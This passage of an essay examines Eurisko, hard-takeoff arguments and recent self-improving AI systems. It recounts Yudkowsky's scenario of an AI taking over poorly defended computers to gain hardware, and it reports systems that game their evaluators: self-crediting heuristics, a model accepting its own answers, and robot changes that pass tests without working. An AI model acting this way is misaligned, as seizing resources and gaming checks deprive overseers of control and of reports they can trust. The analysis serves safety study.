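The gains rise, peak in rounds 2 and 3, and then fade, with a final total of about 83.5. If k had stayed at 1.2, the total would have reached about 260 by round 9 and kept growing faster. So starting with k above 1 does not guarantee an explosion. Someone who saw only the first two rounds would probably predict one, and someone who saw only the last few might conclude that the loop had never worked.

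Fading returns can still add up to a large total. If k starts at 1.2 but falls by only 0.01 each round, the gains peak at about 72 and add up to roughly 1,760. If k starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 each round, the total is about 5,350. All these loops end in a plateau, but at very different heights. Nobody knows which of these curves Eurisko followed.

Researchers now try to estimate such numbers for AI research. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, uses a quantity r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. It plays the same role as the exponent a in the equation above, so progress speeds up when r is above 1. In one calculation, he starts with r at about 1.7 and assumes software could become ten billion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. He also assumes r falls by 0.17 with every tenfold gain, reaching zero at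 those limits. On those assumptions, r would stay above 1 until software was about 13,000 times more efficient.

Others think r is already too low. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, research also needs computing power for experiments, and allowing for this bottleneck cuts the effective returns by a factor of about three, to below 1. The disagreement is about whether AI research would speed up at all, and a program Lenat ran around 1980 has little bearing on it.

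### Would more hardware have helped?

Eurisko ran on a single Xerox computer, which raises the question of whether it stalled for lack of computing power. Yudkowsky discussed the general question in *Hard Takeoff*, where he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that is still improving, but so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. To an observer, it would seem to have stopped. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more machines legally, and gains 10,000 times as much computing power.

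He guessed that this might make the AI improve itself ten times as fast, which would cut the fifty years to five. He also expected the extra hardware to help indirectly by raising k, because each improvement to the code would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware and so do more to bring about the next improvement. He compared this to a pile of uranium. Adding more uranium does not change how its atoms behave, but it gives each neutron more chances to split an atom, and at some point the reaction sustains itself.

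Fermi's reactor shows that earlier plateaus can be a poor guide to what happens next. Yudkowsky describes how the team started it by pulling out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi correctly predicted that this time it would not level off. An observer who knew only about the earlier plateaus would have expected another one. Fermi could predict the change because he understood the physics, but nobody understands self-improving programs nearly as well.

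A series of plateaus would have been more informative than one. A subcritical nuclear pile settles at a level proportional to 1 / (1 − k), where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles that level, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it ten times as high. Increasingly high plateaus are therefore a sign that the threshold, k = 1, is near. Eurisko left a single plateau of unknown height, so researchers would need to compare it with stronger programs on the same tasks to see whether plateaus were rising in this way.

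Hardware also helps some programs much more than others. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. He thought a poor algorithm would gain only a fixed amount from each tenfold increase in computing power, citing chess programs, which needed exponentially more searching for steady gains in rating. By contrast, he saw no sign that human intelligence had required exponentially larger brains. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size. He admitted that such biological comparisons were risky, partly because evolution had improved the brain's design as well as its size.

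Eurisko was probably closer to the chess programs. It made new ideas mostly by small edits, and a useful change to a long piece of code may need several edits at once. If there are 100 possible edits at each step, there are 10,000 combinations of two edits, and each further edit multiplies the number by 100. A computer 10,000 times as fast could search for changes only two edits longer in the same time. Good heuristics would reduce the number of combinations to search, but Eurisko found few heuristics for editing programs.

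The answer also depends on the field. In Traveller, Eurisko had run out of things to try, so a faster machine would have reached the same plateau sooner. In chip design, where interesting devices were rare, more computing power would probably have produced more of them, whether or not it made the program better at designing them.

Lenat himself would then have become the slowest part of the process. At 10,000 times the speed, the 1,300 hours of fleet design would have taken less than eight minutes, and the 12 hours between his reviews about four seconds. He could have stopped the machine a hundred times to review its work, which would have wasted most of the extra speed, or let it run, which would have quickly tested his belief that Eurisko would eventually correct its own mistakes.

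## Could Eurisko itself have been dangerous?

Lenat ran Eurisko for well over 10,000 hours, and it harmed nobody. Running it may still have been unwise, just as it is reckless to point an unfamiliar gun at a friend and pull the trigger, even if the gun turns out to be empty. Whether Eurisko could have run away is a separate question from whether anyone could have known beforehand that it would not.

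### An accidental test

In his post of 25 November 2008, Yudkowsky noted that Eurisko's access to its own heuristics had produced a Traveller champion and no catastrophe. He joked that it is "a little harder than that to destroy the world", "as Lenat's experimental test informed us". His serious point was that people knew Eurisko was harmless because Lenat had run it, and nobody had worked it out in advance.

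Lenat's account gives good reasons to think Eurisko was never close to runaway self-improvement. It stopped finding new ideas in Traveller, and its changes to its own control loop always caused bugs. To endanger people outside the laboratory, it would have needed to improve far more and find a way to act on the world. It produced rules and designs, which had no effect until Lenat entered a fleet in a tournament or Gibbons built a device. The worst damage Lenat describes was to the program's own Lisp environment.

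The second question is harder, but Lenat knew more than someone switching on an unknown machine would. By the summer of 1981, he had plenty of evidence that his programs improved only with difficulty. He had watched AM slow down, then spent years with versions of Eurisko in which almost every change to a heuristic ruined it.

Such evidence is reassuring only if danger builds up gradually. A commenter on the 2009 post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* doubted that it does. The commenter thought any self-modifying program even slightly more impressive than earlier ones had a noticeable chance of ending badly, and that a series of impressive programs would eventually lead to a disastrous one, but didn't know how long the series was.

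### A 5 percent chance

Yudkowsky may once have estimated the risk. According to *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired News profile (McCullagh, 2001), a researcher started up a program that he hoped would be "AI-like", and Yudkowsky said he believed there was a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. The Singularity is a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can predict what follows.

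The article names neither the researcher nor the program. Readers who argued about the article in 2014 thought the program was Eurisko, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If they were right, Yudkowsky was judging the risk long afterwards, since he was 21 in April 2001 and therefore a toddler when Eurisko won its first tournament.

One of those readers thought that 5 percent was far too high, because Eurisko and even its much larger successor Cyc had fallen so far short of a takeoff. Another answered with an analogy. Suppose someone knows roughly how an atomic bomb works, but not how much uranium it needs, and sees a person about to smash together two fist-sized lumps of uranium-238. That observer might reasonably estimate a 50 percent chance of a huge explosion, even if the lumps turn out to be much too small. A third reader pointed out that no amount of uranium-238 would explode in this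 way, since bombs need a different isotope. The correction supports the analogy, because the real chance was zero and the observer could not have known that.

The analogy shows that a harmless outcome doesn't make an earlier worry foolish, but it doesn't justify the 5 percent figure for Eurisko, since ignorance alone does not favour 5 percent over 0.005 percent. Good's essay was available in 1981, and his argument started from a machine far more capable than Eurisko. Anyone who applied it to Eurisko would have had reason to choose a figure well below 5 percent. They could not have justified a figure of zero, because Good had not shown that a weaker machine could never take off.

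A long run of harmless programs would normally suggest that such an estimate was too high. If every new self-modifying program carried an independent 5 percent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 14 programs would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent.

But one of the 2009 commenters suggested, as a "silly" explanation for AI's slow progress, that in worlds where AI had not stagnated, nobody would be alive to discuss it. Another took the idea seriously. If a runaway program would kill everyone, survivors will never find such a disaster in their past, whether the risk was large or small.

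People disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence from everyone's survival. But we also have Lenat's description of how Eurisko failed, which does not resemble a near miss. In a near miss, Eurisko would presumably have found useful heuristics faster and faster, or made successful changes to its control loop.

### The proposal to rebuild it

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* proposed that volunteers from LessWrong write an open-source version that anyone could run. A programmer in Russia wrote the proposal after struggling to get hold of Lenat's main paper. The programmer thought it "laughable" that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough in almost thirty years, and claimed that nobody had even seriously tried. That claim overlooked Haase's work at MIT in the 1980s, but outsiders could not inspect Lenat's code.

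A reader, Richard Kennaway, soon put three of Lenat's papers online. After reading them for half an hour, one participant still could not work out what the main loop looked like, and told anyone who was worried that they could stop worrying for now. Lenat's 1983 paper does outline the loop, but turning the outline into a working program would have required a lot of invention. Others got a little further with AM. One had compiled a version that a professor at the University of Texas had written years earlier, and another was adapting AM to chess for a school project.

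Judging by the replies, it was Yudkowsky who wrote that he was glad Lenat had not published the source code, and that rebuilding Eurisko would not benefit humanity. He thought this line of work led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of tasks people can, but not to Friendly AI. Friendly AI was his term for an AI that stays reliably good for people even as it rewrites itself.

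A reader called Thom took Yudkowsky to mean that nobody should work on AGI before solving the problem of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was not exactly what he meant. He argued that keeping an AI friendly would require precise self-modification, which required a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying. He had in mind something like probability theory and decision theory, but more powerful. Eurisko belonged to a different tradition, that of throwing together whatever worked. He wrote that this approach, if followed far enough, was "a path that leads to shattered planets", but that Eurisko was only a first step and had not gone far enough to do any such thing.

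Some arithmetic helps explain why he cared about precision. Suppose each change a system makes to itself has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, independently of the others. After a million changes, the chance that its goals are still intact is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After ten million, it is less than 1 in 20,000. So testing each change and keeping the ones that seem to work is not enough if some mistakes escape the test and cannot be undone.

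Eurisko learned from mistakes that could be undone, such as replacing AND with OR in a heuristic. Learning this way does little harm when a bad rule only wastes an afternoon of computing time, but it would be a poor way to design a machine that could resist correction. Yudkowsky's objection is persuasive on this point.

It is less clear that a copy of Eurisko would have brought such a machine any closer. One commenter argued that the invention of computers was also a first step on the dangerous path, and that Eurisko hardly deserved special mention. Since people had already taken that first step, the commenter said, they should worry about the next one, which nobody had taken. The commenter conceded that the next step could well be rebuilding Eurisko, but it could also be something else, such as running a neural network on a supercomputer.

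Others defended trial and error as a source of knowledge. When someone compared ad hoc AI to sticking feathers on an aircraft and hoping it would fly, another reader replied that tinkerers had built working aeroplanes before anyone could design them from pure theory. A commenter using the name asciilifeform thought that studying Friendly AI without a working AGI was like inventing a safety switch for electrical faults before discovering electricity. One participant had stopped favouring ad hoc projects. This person still thought a takeoff from one of them was "just barely" feasible, but no longer expected them to teach researchers much about making AI safe.

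### Would secrecy have helped?

If a program like Eurisko is a step towards something dangerous, hiding the code might slow other people down. Several commenters disliked this idea, and one called it "security by obscurity", the programmers' term for systems that are safe only while attackers don't know how they work. When someone asked for a real solution, the reply was that well-meaning researchers should know as much as reckless ones, so that they could build defences in time.

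That answer assumes that defence can keep up with attack, which nobody in the discussion established. If the first team to succeed gains an overwhelming lead, sharing the method mainly increases the number of teams that might succeed carelessly. But keeping code secret prevents outsiders from finding out whether it is dangerous. Asciilifeform suspected that Eurisko was a "mechanical Turk", a supposed machine with a person secretly doing the work, and was surprised that Yudkowsky accepted Lenat's claims and even considered the program dangerous. Publishing the code could have settled that disagreement.

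Nobody knew why Lenat had kept the code to himself. Commenters guessed that he had exaggerated his results, had commercial plans or feared misuse, but Yudkowsky himself doubted that Lenat shared his concerns. Lenat's secrecy therefore gives little reason to think the program was dangerous.

### When should a tiny risk stop an experiment?

The precautionary argument is that a risk far too small to notice can still be a good reason not to run a program if the possible loss is large enough. About 4.5 billion people were alive in 1981. If Eurisko's first run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them, the expected loss was 4,500 lives, which winning a war game could not justify.

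The one-in-a-million figure has no clear basis. Someone could assign the same risk to a new compiler or a weather model, and nobody could disprove it. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that one experiment is riskier than ordinary work. In Eurisko's case there was a reason, because the program could change its own rules for making changes. That justified considering the risk before running it, but did not show that the risk was one in a million.

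The calculation also has to include the danger of holding back. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a post addressed to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, raises the possibility that excessive caution is itself a threat to humanity's survival. A civilisation that develops too slowly might meet a fatal natural disaster before it has the technology to survive one. If p is the chance that an experiment causes a catastrophe, q the chance that giving it up does, L the loss and B the ordinary benefit, the experiment is worth running when

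B > (p − q) × L

When L is enormous, the formula's result depends almost entirely on whether p is larger than q. If both are guesses of about the same size, the formula doesn't help with the decision.

In the 2009 discussion, a commenter called rwallace argued that q was the larger. Humanity could not survive forever on one planet with dwindling resources, and to escape it needed better technology, including much smarter software. Fear of AI might drive talented people away from building that software until the opportunity had passed. Another commenter replied by splitting this into six conditions that all had to hold, and guessed a probability for each:

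| Condition | Guess |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on breakthroughs in managing complexity | 0.5 |
| Strong recursive self-improvement is impossible | 0.9 |
| Human-level AI is neither possible nor dangerous in the near future | 0.9 |
| Someone working on it is nevertheless crucial to those breakthroughs | 0.1 |
| Worries about friendliness put that person off | 0.01 |
| Humanity has only a short time in which to make the breakthroughs | 0.05 |

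The product is about 1 in 50,000. A participant had earlier suggested 1 in 10,000 as the level at which somebody ought to look into a risk, so rwallace's scenario falls below it. But if the three smallest guesses are each too low by a factor of three, the product rises to about 1 in 1,800, well above that level. The exercise is useful for showing the assumptions, but it cannot reliably rank two remote dangers. A similar estimate for a disaster caused by Eurisko would be just as sensitive to small changes in the guesses.

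Precautions with few drawbacks are easier to justify, because no one has to know p exactly. Some readers wanted a secure sandbox, an environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. One suggested running the program on a deliberately slow processor. Another proposed an AI that could only output proofs of theorems and whose memory would be wiped after every run.

A sandbox is useful on a program's first run, when nobody yet knows how strong the program is. Isolation may not hold a vastly superior intelligence, but it can contain a mediocre one while people find out which they have. A sceptic objected that a sandbox was pointless because a weak AI didn't need one and nobody should rely on one to hold an AI strong enough to be a worry, but this overlooks programs whose strength is still unknown.

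By this standard, Lenat's precautions were probably adequate, although he was not trying to protect the world. He checked the results after roughly every 12 hours of machine time and eventually prevented the program from modifying some of its code. Twelve hours would be too long to leave a quickly improving program unattended, but Eurisko gave no sign of improving quickly. Forbidding the experiment would have required much stronger evidence of danger than anyone had in 1981.

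### What the recovered code adds

People have been able to run Lenat's recovered code since its discovery in 2023, and nobody has reported any harm. This adds very little to what his own runs had shown, because he had already run the program for thousands of hours and a short run repeats the safest part of that experiment.

A long run on a modern computer would be more informative. One of the 2009 commenters asked whether Eurisko would have been a bigger step towards powerful AI on present-day hardware, or whether it fizzled because it lacked a richer ability to improve itself. Lenat's computing times for fleets, mathematics and chips total about 11,800 hours. A machine 10,000 times as fast as his could repeat all of that in about 70 minutes and do 40 times as much in a weekend. If the program still stalled, its limits were probably in its design or its stock of knowledge. There is little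 reason to fear such a run, because the program would still have the same methods and the same few fields to work on.

The evidence would not carry over to a version of Eurisko with substantial additions, since Lenat's runs tested only the program without them. According to the announcement quoted in *EURISKO resurfaced*, Lenat originally meant Cyc to be a knowledge assistant for Eurisko's discovery engine. Someone could now try a similar combination by letting a language model propose or judge the heuristics, but they would need to assess the new system's risks afresh before running it.

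## Do current self-improving systems plateau as Eurisko did?

Language models have the broad knowledge that Lenat thought Eurisko lacked, and since 2025 researchers have built several self-improving programs around them. These programs are better documented than Eurisko. Their developers report scores from runs of known length, and some developers also ran versions that could not change their own method of improvement.

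Recursive self-improvement depends on whether the changes a program keeps also affect how it makes later ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing systems into three levels on this basis. Some, such as AlphaEvolve, improve a solution under a fixed procedure. Others, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, modify the agent that makes the changes, and a few, such as its successor DGM-Hyperagents, modify the process that generates later changes.

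### AlphaEvolve: better programs, same search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator scores the results, and AlphaEvolve adds the best correct programs to its database for the models to change further.

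AlphaEvolve improves programs much as Eurisko improved fleet designs, but with language models making the edits instead of rules. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's search procedure stays fixed. Later rounds start from better programs, but AlphaEvolve does not get better at searching.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to Eurisko's search for heuristics in some of the work in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), where the programs it evolves are themselves search heuristics. The evaluator gives each one a fixed amount of time and scores it by the best mathematical construction it finds. A better heuristic speeds up the search for constructions, but AlphaEvolve does not use it to rewrite itself.

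If AlphaEvolve's scores on a problem level off, the search may have stopped generating useful new candidates, or it may have found the best possible answer to that problem. Neither would reveal a limit on recursive self-improvement.

People also guide much of the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Lenat judged Eurisko's ideas after each run, whereas AlphaEvolve's users apply most of their judgement when designing the evaluator.

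### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

Their program starts with one coding agent, which uses a language model to write and edit software. The model's weights never change. The agent can edit only its scaffold, which is the code around the model, including its prompts, its tools and the order in which it does things. Each round has three steps:

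1. The program picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. It favours agents that have high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent analyses the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and then 50 more if it passes that stage. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

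After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. One useful change let the editing tool work on particular lines instead of only showing or replacing whole files. Another had the agent try several solutions and use a language model to choose the best.

On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark suggests that part of the improvement on the 50 tasks came from luck or from fitting those tasks.

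For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, so better agents could not help produce their successors. Nobody made this kind of comparison with Eurisko.

| Version | SWE-bench after 80 rounds | Polyglot after 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
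| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a fixed improver, the program still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not require recursion. The other 11 points suggest that recursion helped. This difference is unlikely to be pure chance, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot varied by only about 2 points. The version with a fixed improver gained quickly at first and then levelled off.

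The full system also got better at changing code without breaking it. About 51% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. Eurisko never got better at changing its own control loop without breaking it.

The archive mattered even more than the recursion. The line of agents that led to the best one on SWE-bench got worse at rounds 4 and 56 before improving again. A program that kept only its latest version could not go back to an earlier one after a bad change, and it made no progress on Polyglot.

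It is less clear how general the improvements were. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. But the best Polyglot agent raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, though a gain of about one point is weak support.

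The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the full system would have kept improving in a longer run, so its final score of 50% may not be a plateau.

### A program that can edit its own improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed mechanism for turning test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction by combining the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes into a single program, which can edit both. The part that makes the changes works like a metaheuristic that can apply to itself. The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

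Being able to edit the improver gave no advantage in coding. The median score over five runs rose from 14% to 34% on the same 50 Polyglot tasks, slightly below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 38%.

The new system did better in fields where skill at the task does not make an agent good at editing programs. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, its accuracy rose from 0% to 71% over 100 rounds, while the median with a fixed improver stayed at 0%. The starting figure exaggerates the progress, because the original agent gave its answers in the wrong format, but 71% was still above the 63% of a human-designed reviewing program.

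In another version, people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed mechanism to the new task by hand. This version reached 59%, and its difference from the editable improver's 71% was not statistically significant. The editable improver therefore did about as well as the version adapted by hand, without needing people to adapt it to each field.

The next experiment was the most direct test of recursion. The researchers took agents evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave them the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze the improver and measured how much accuracy rose in 50 rounds.

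| What they carried over | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 points |
| The part that does the tasks | 10.0 points |
| The improver | 62.0 points |
| Both | 63.0 points |

The program had become better at improving programs, including in a field it had never worked on. Its code shows some of the reasons. It had built a record of scores over time and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. In one run, that memory contained a note that a recent change had made the agent accept 94% of papers and had cut its accuracy from 61% to 52%, followed by a plan to correct this.

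But the gains did not keep growing. When the program started with the carried-over agents and could keep modifying its improver, it reached 64% in 200 rounds. It had already reached 63% in 50 rounds with the same starting agents and the improver frozen. A run from scratch reached 61% in 200 rounds, which was not significantly lower. A better improver gave the program a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the level the program could eventually reach.

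Zhang and colleagues point out that gains become harder to achieve as scores rise. They also say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The systems side by side

Eurisko could change more kinds of things than any of these systems, but Lenat left the poorest record of its progress.

| | Eurisko | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
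| What may change | Concepts, heuristics, metaheuristics, slots and, in principle, the control loop | Programs that solve a given problem | The agent's scaffold | The scaffold, including the improver |
| What stays fixed | The Lisp system and, later, a small protected layer of code | The search procedure and evaluator | The language model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and writing instructions | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents |
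| Evaluator | Simulators, worth scores and Lenat | A scoring program that people supply | Coding benchmarks | Benchmarks in four fields |
| Reported progress | Totals for each field, but no scores over time | Best solutions to separate problems | 20% to 50% in 80 rounds | 0% to 63% in 50 rounds with a carried-over improver, 64% in 200 rounds |
| Do gains level off? | Yes in Traveller, unclear elsewhere | Does not test recursion | Yes with a fixed improver, unknown for the full system | Apparently, in mathematics grading |

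### Why gains shrink

*CoEvoBench*, a benchmark published in November 2026, shows the same tendency more broadly. In it, language models act as researchers who develop an AI system over many rounds. In most runs, the first new version brought most of the total improvement, and improving an already improved system contributed least. Only two versions set new records late in development, both after the model acting as researcher had revised the scaffold and then retrained the system's own model to suit it. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor may be limited partly by their frozen models.

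Part of the slowdown comes from the scoring. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to any score with a ceiling. Let B be the highest possible score, V₀ the starting score and ηₜ the average gain in round t. If every gain is positive, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

SWE-bench scores cannot exceed 100%, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which started at 20%, could gain at most 80 points. Gains on this test must therefore shrink towards zero, even for a program on its way to an intelligence explosion.

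Benchmark scores have a fixed maximum, so a flattening curve is weak evidence that returns must diminish. A fairer test would give the program harder tasks as it improved, or measure something without a fixed maximum, such as how quickly it finds useful changes. If the limit on performance can rise, a program can escape the plateau, but only if its gains stay above some minimum. If they shrink below it, performance levels off even while the scaffold keeps growing.

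A different explanation is that a system below some threshold cannot keep improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, say that self-improvement loops usually level off quickly. They conjecture that lasting self-improvement requires a system that can simulate its own workings well enough to find and fix its faults, and they see no evidence that current language models can do this fully. The conjecture fits the shrinking gains, but they have no way to measure how close a system is to the threshold.

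### How to test for a better improver

Most studies of self-improvement do not measure the improver itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select changes, but only 22% checked the results of two or more repeats of the whole process.

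Only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver compared an earlier improver with a later one using the same starting system and budget. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Without it, a later improver usually works on a better system, and its results may owe more to that system than to the improver. The mathematics-grading experiment has the form of a swap test when it carries over only the improver.

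One swap test can show that an improver got better, but it takes a series of them to show whether improvement is speeding up. Suppose researchers save the improver after 0, 50, 100 and 150 rounds and give each copy the same weak program to work on. If the four copies raise the program's score by 10, 20, 25 and 27 points, improvement is slowing. If they raise it by 10, 12, 16 and 24 points, improvement is speeding up, even though the last figure is lower than in the first series. The researchers would also have to count the resources used to produce each improver, because a small gain may not justify a large increase in resources.

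Data from a series of successive improvers could distinguish a plateau from runaway self-improvement. *Hyperagents* provides only two points in such a series, the original improver and an evolved one, which is too few to show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

### An evaluator that the system cannot capture

Two papers from July 2026 revisit Eurisko because of its trouble with evaluation. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) describes it as an early attempt at a system that extends its own evaluator, since its heuristics could change the rules for deciding what was worth pursuing. Cao and Yang take the self-crediting heuristics as a warning that a system rewarded for satisfying a proxy for value will find ways to do so without producing anything valuable.

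*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's criticism that Eurisko depended on its user for evaluation, and argues that current systems still need reliable ways to judge and verify their own changes. Schmidhuber co-wrote the survey, so it does not independently confirm his criticism.

Both papers support the lesson that a self-improving system needs a reliable evaluator it cannot manipulate. This lesson is more convincing as a warning than as an explanation of Eurisko's plateau, because Lenat did not attribute the plateau to false credit.

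Similar failures have occurred in recent experiments. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model that learned from its own judgements accepted more and more of its own answers, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. They also cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task. Both systems found changes that scored well without helping, and neither had to rewrite its evaluator to do so.

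AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor avoid the crudest form of capture because people keep the evaluator where the program cannot edit it. *Hyperagents* reports that its agents also have no access to the final test tasks, but acknowledges that they could still exploit weaknesses in the training scores.

A fixed evaluator can score a faster sorting program, but it may miss the value of a new concept that becomes clear only when people use it later. Cao and Yang call this limitation the verifier gap. They place AlphaEvolve among systems that search within a space people have defined, and think no current system can both invent new basic concepts and revise the standards for judging them. On this view, researchers now avoid some of Eurisko's problems partly by attempting less than Lenat did.

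Cao and Yang also suggest a test for new concepts: keep one only if the work it saves over a family of problems outweighs the storage it needs. For example, a definition that takes 20 lines of code and shortens each later program by 3 lines produces a net saving after seven programs. They would guide the search with estimates of value that are quick to compute, correct them whenever real results arrive, and remove concepts whose absence does no harm. This test would probably have caught H59, which was credited with conjectures it had contributed nothing to.

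In contrast, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) proposes that agents inspect one another's code and combine compatible changes without using test scores to decide what to keep. Agents therefore can't get changes kept by chasing a score. But the system must then rely on its own judgement to select changes, which is where Eurisko went wrong, so testing the final agent separately becomes more important.

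### AI's part in AI research

The experiments so far have tested changes to the scaffolds around models that people trained. The companies that train these models are part of a larger loop, because their staff use AI to build the next generation of AI. This loop can change the models' weights and training methods, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped evaluate its own contribution. The figures may still be right, but an outside check would be more useful here than for most measurements.

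Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. This too is the company's own finding. Some arithmetic shows that it is compatible with the 26%, though the two may seem to conflict at first.

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, and people took as long as before on the remaining 74%, research would take 74% of the original time, making it 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 50% of the work to make research twice as fast, 90% to make it ten times as fast, and 99% to make it a hundred times as fast.

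The real effect could be smaller, because the work AI leads still takes time and people still have to supervise it. It could also be larger, because AI helps with work that people lead. The calculation mainly shows that AI's share of the work can rise very quickly while overall progress speeds up only a little.

Lenat gave Eurisko about 40% of the credit for its 1981 win, a larger share than Anthropic gives Claude, but runaway self-improvement did not follow. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how much one improvement helps produce the next.

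In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback from AI to AI research is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. In the terms used for Yudkowsky's compiler, k is below 1, so progress still depends on people and other inputs from outside the loop.

### Flatline or foom?

Yudkowsky expected a system that fed its improvements back into itself to progress either very fast, which he called "foom", or hardly at all. Nothing in the evidence from 2025 and 2026 resembles a foom. In mathematics grading, gains almost stopped once the program had a good improver, which looks like a flatline. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, recursion added 11 points over 80 rounds, a result between the two extremes.

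AI research at companies is a harder case for him, because a loop with k below 1 need not plateau if people keep adding to it. Suppose human researchers contribute an improvement of size h every year, and the loop returns a fraction k of each gain as further improvement. Each year's contribution eventually adds h / (1 − k), by the same sum as for the compiler. Progress is 25% faster than people alone would achieve if k is 0.2, and twice as fast if k is 0.5. In both cases it continues at a steady rate for as long as people keep working. Any constant k between 0 and 1 produces this outcome, so it does not require a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. If Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling is right and this simple model roughly fits, k at the company is below 0.5.

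Yudkowsky could say that such a loop has flatlined, because it would stop without continued human effort. That is a fair reading of what he wrote about Eurisko, but it would count even decades of rapid, AI-assisted progress as a flatline, and few readers would understand the word that way.

He gave a more specific set of predictions on 3 December 2008, in a post called *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*. His theory allowed several paths, including smooth progress up to average human ability, but he listed three outcomes that should not occur:

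- A crude self-modifying AI improves itself from a low level to that of a very smart person, and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to human level, then to that of a very smart person, and then somewhat beyond. It still gains no insight into its own workings, and its ability keeps rising smoothly without an intelligence explosion.
- Many specialised AIs, none of them more capable overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy speeds up together. This was his summary of what he thought Hanson expected.

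Nobody has yet reported a clear case of the first outcome. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor started with simple scaffolds, but these were built around language models that people had already trained, and both systems levelled off or ended their runs far below the level he described. The third outcome fits only in part. Several companies build competing models and the benefits spread through the economy, but each leading model works in many fields, while Yudkowsky's version of Hanson's view had a separate AI for each field.

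The second outcome is the most relevant to language models. Their developers have improved them over several generations, mostly without the models redesigning themselves, and no intelligence explosion has followed. Whether this already counts against Yudkowsky depends on what "human level" means. Models exceed most people at some tasks, but by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research in August 2026. If a model did all of that research better than the company's staff and progress remained smooth, Yudkowsky's prediction would have failed.

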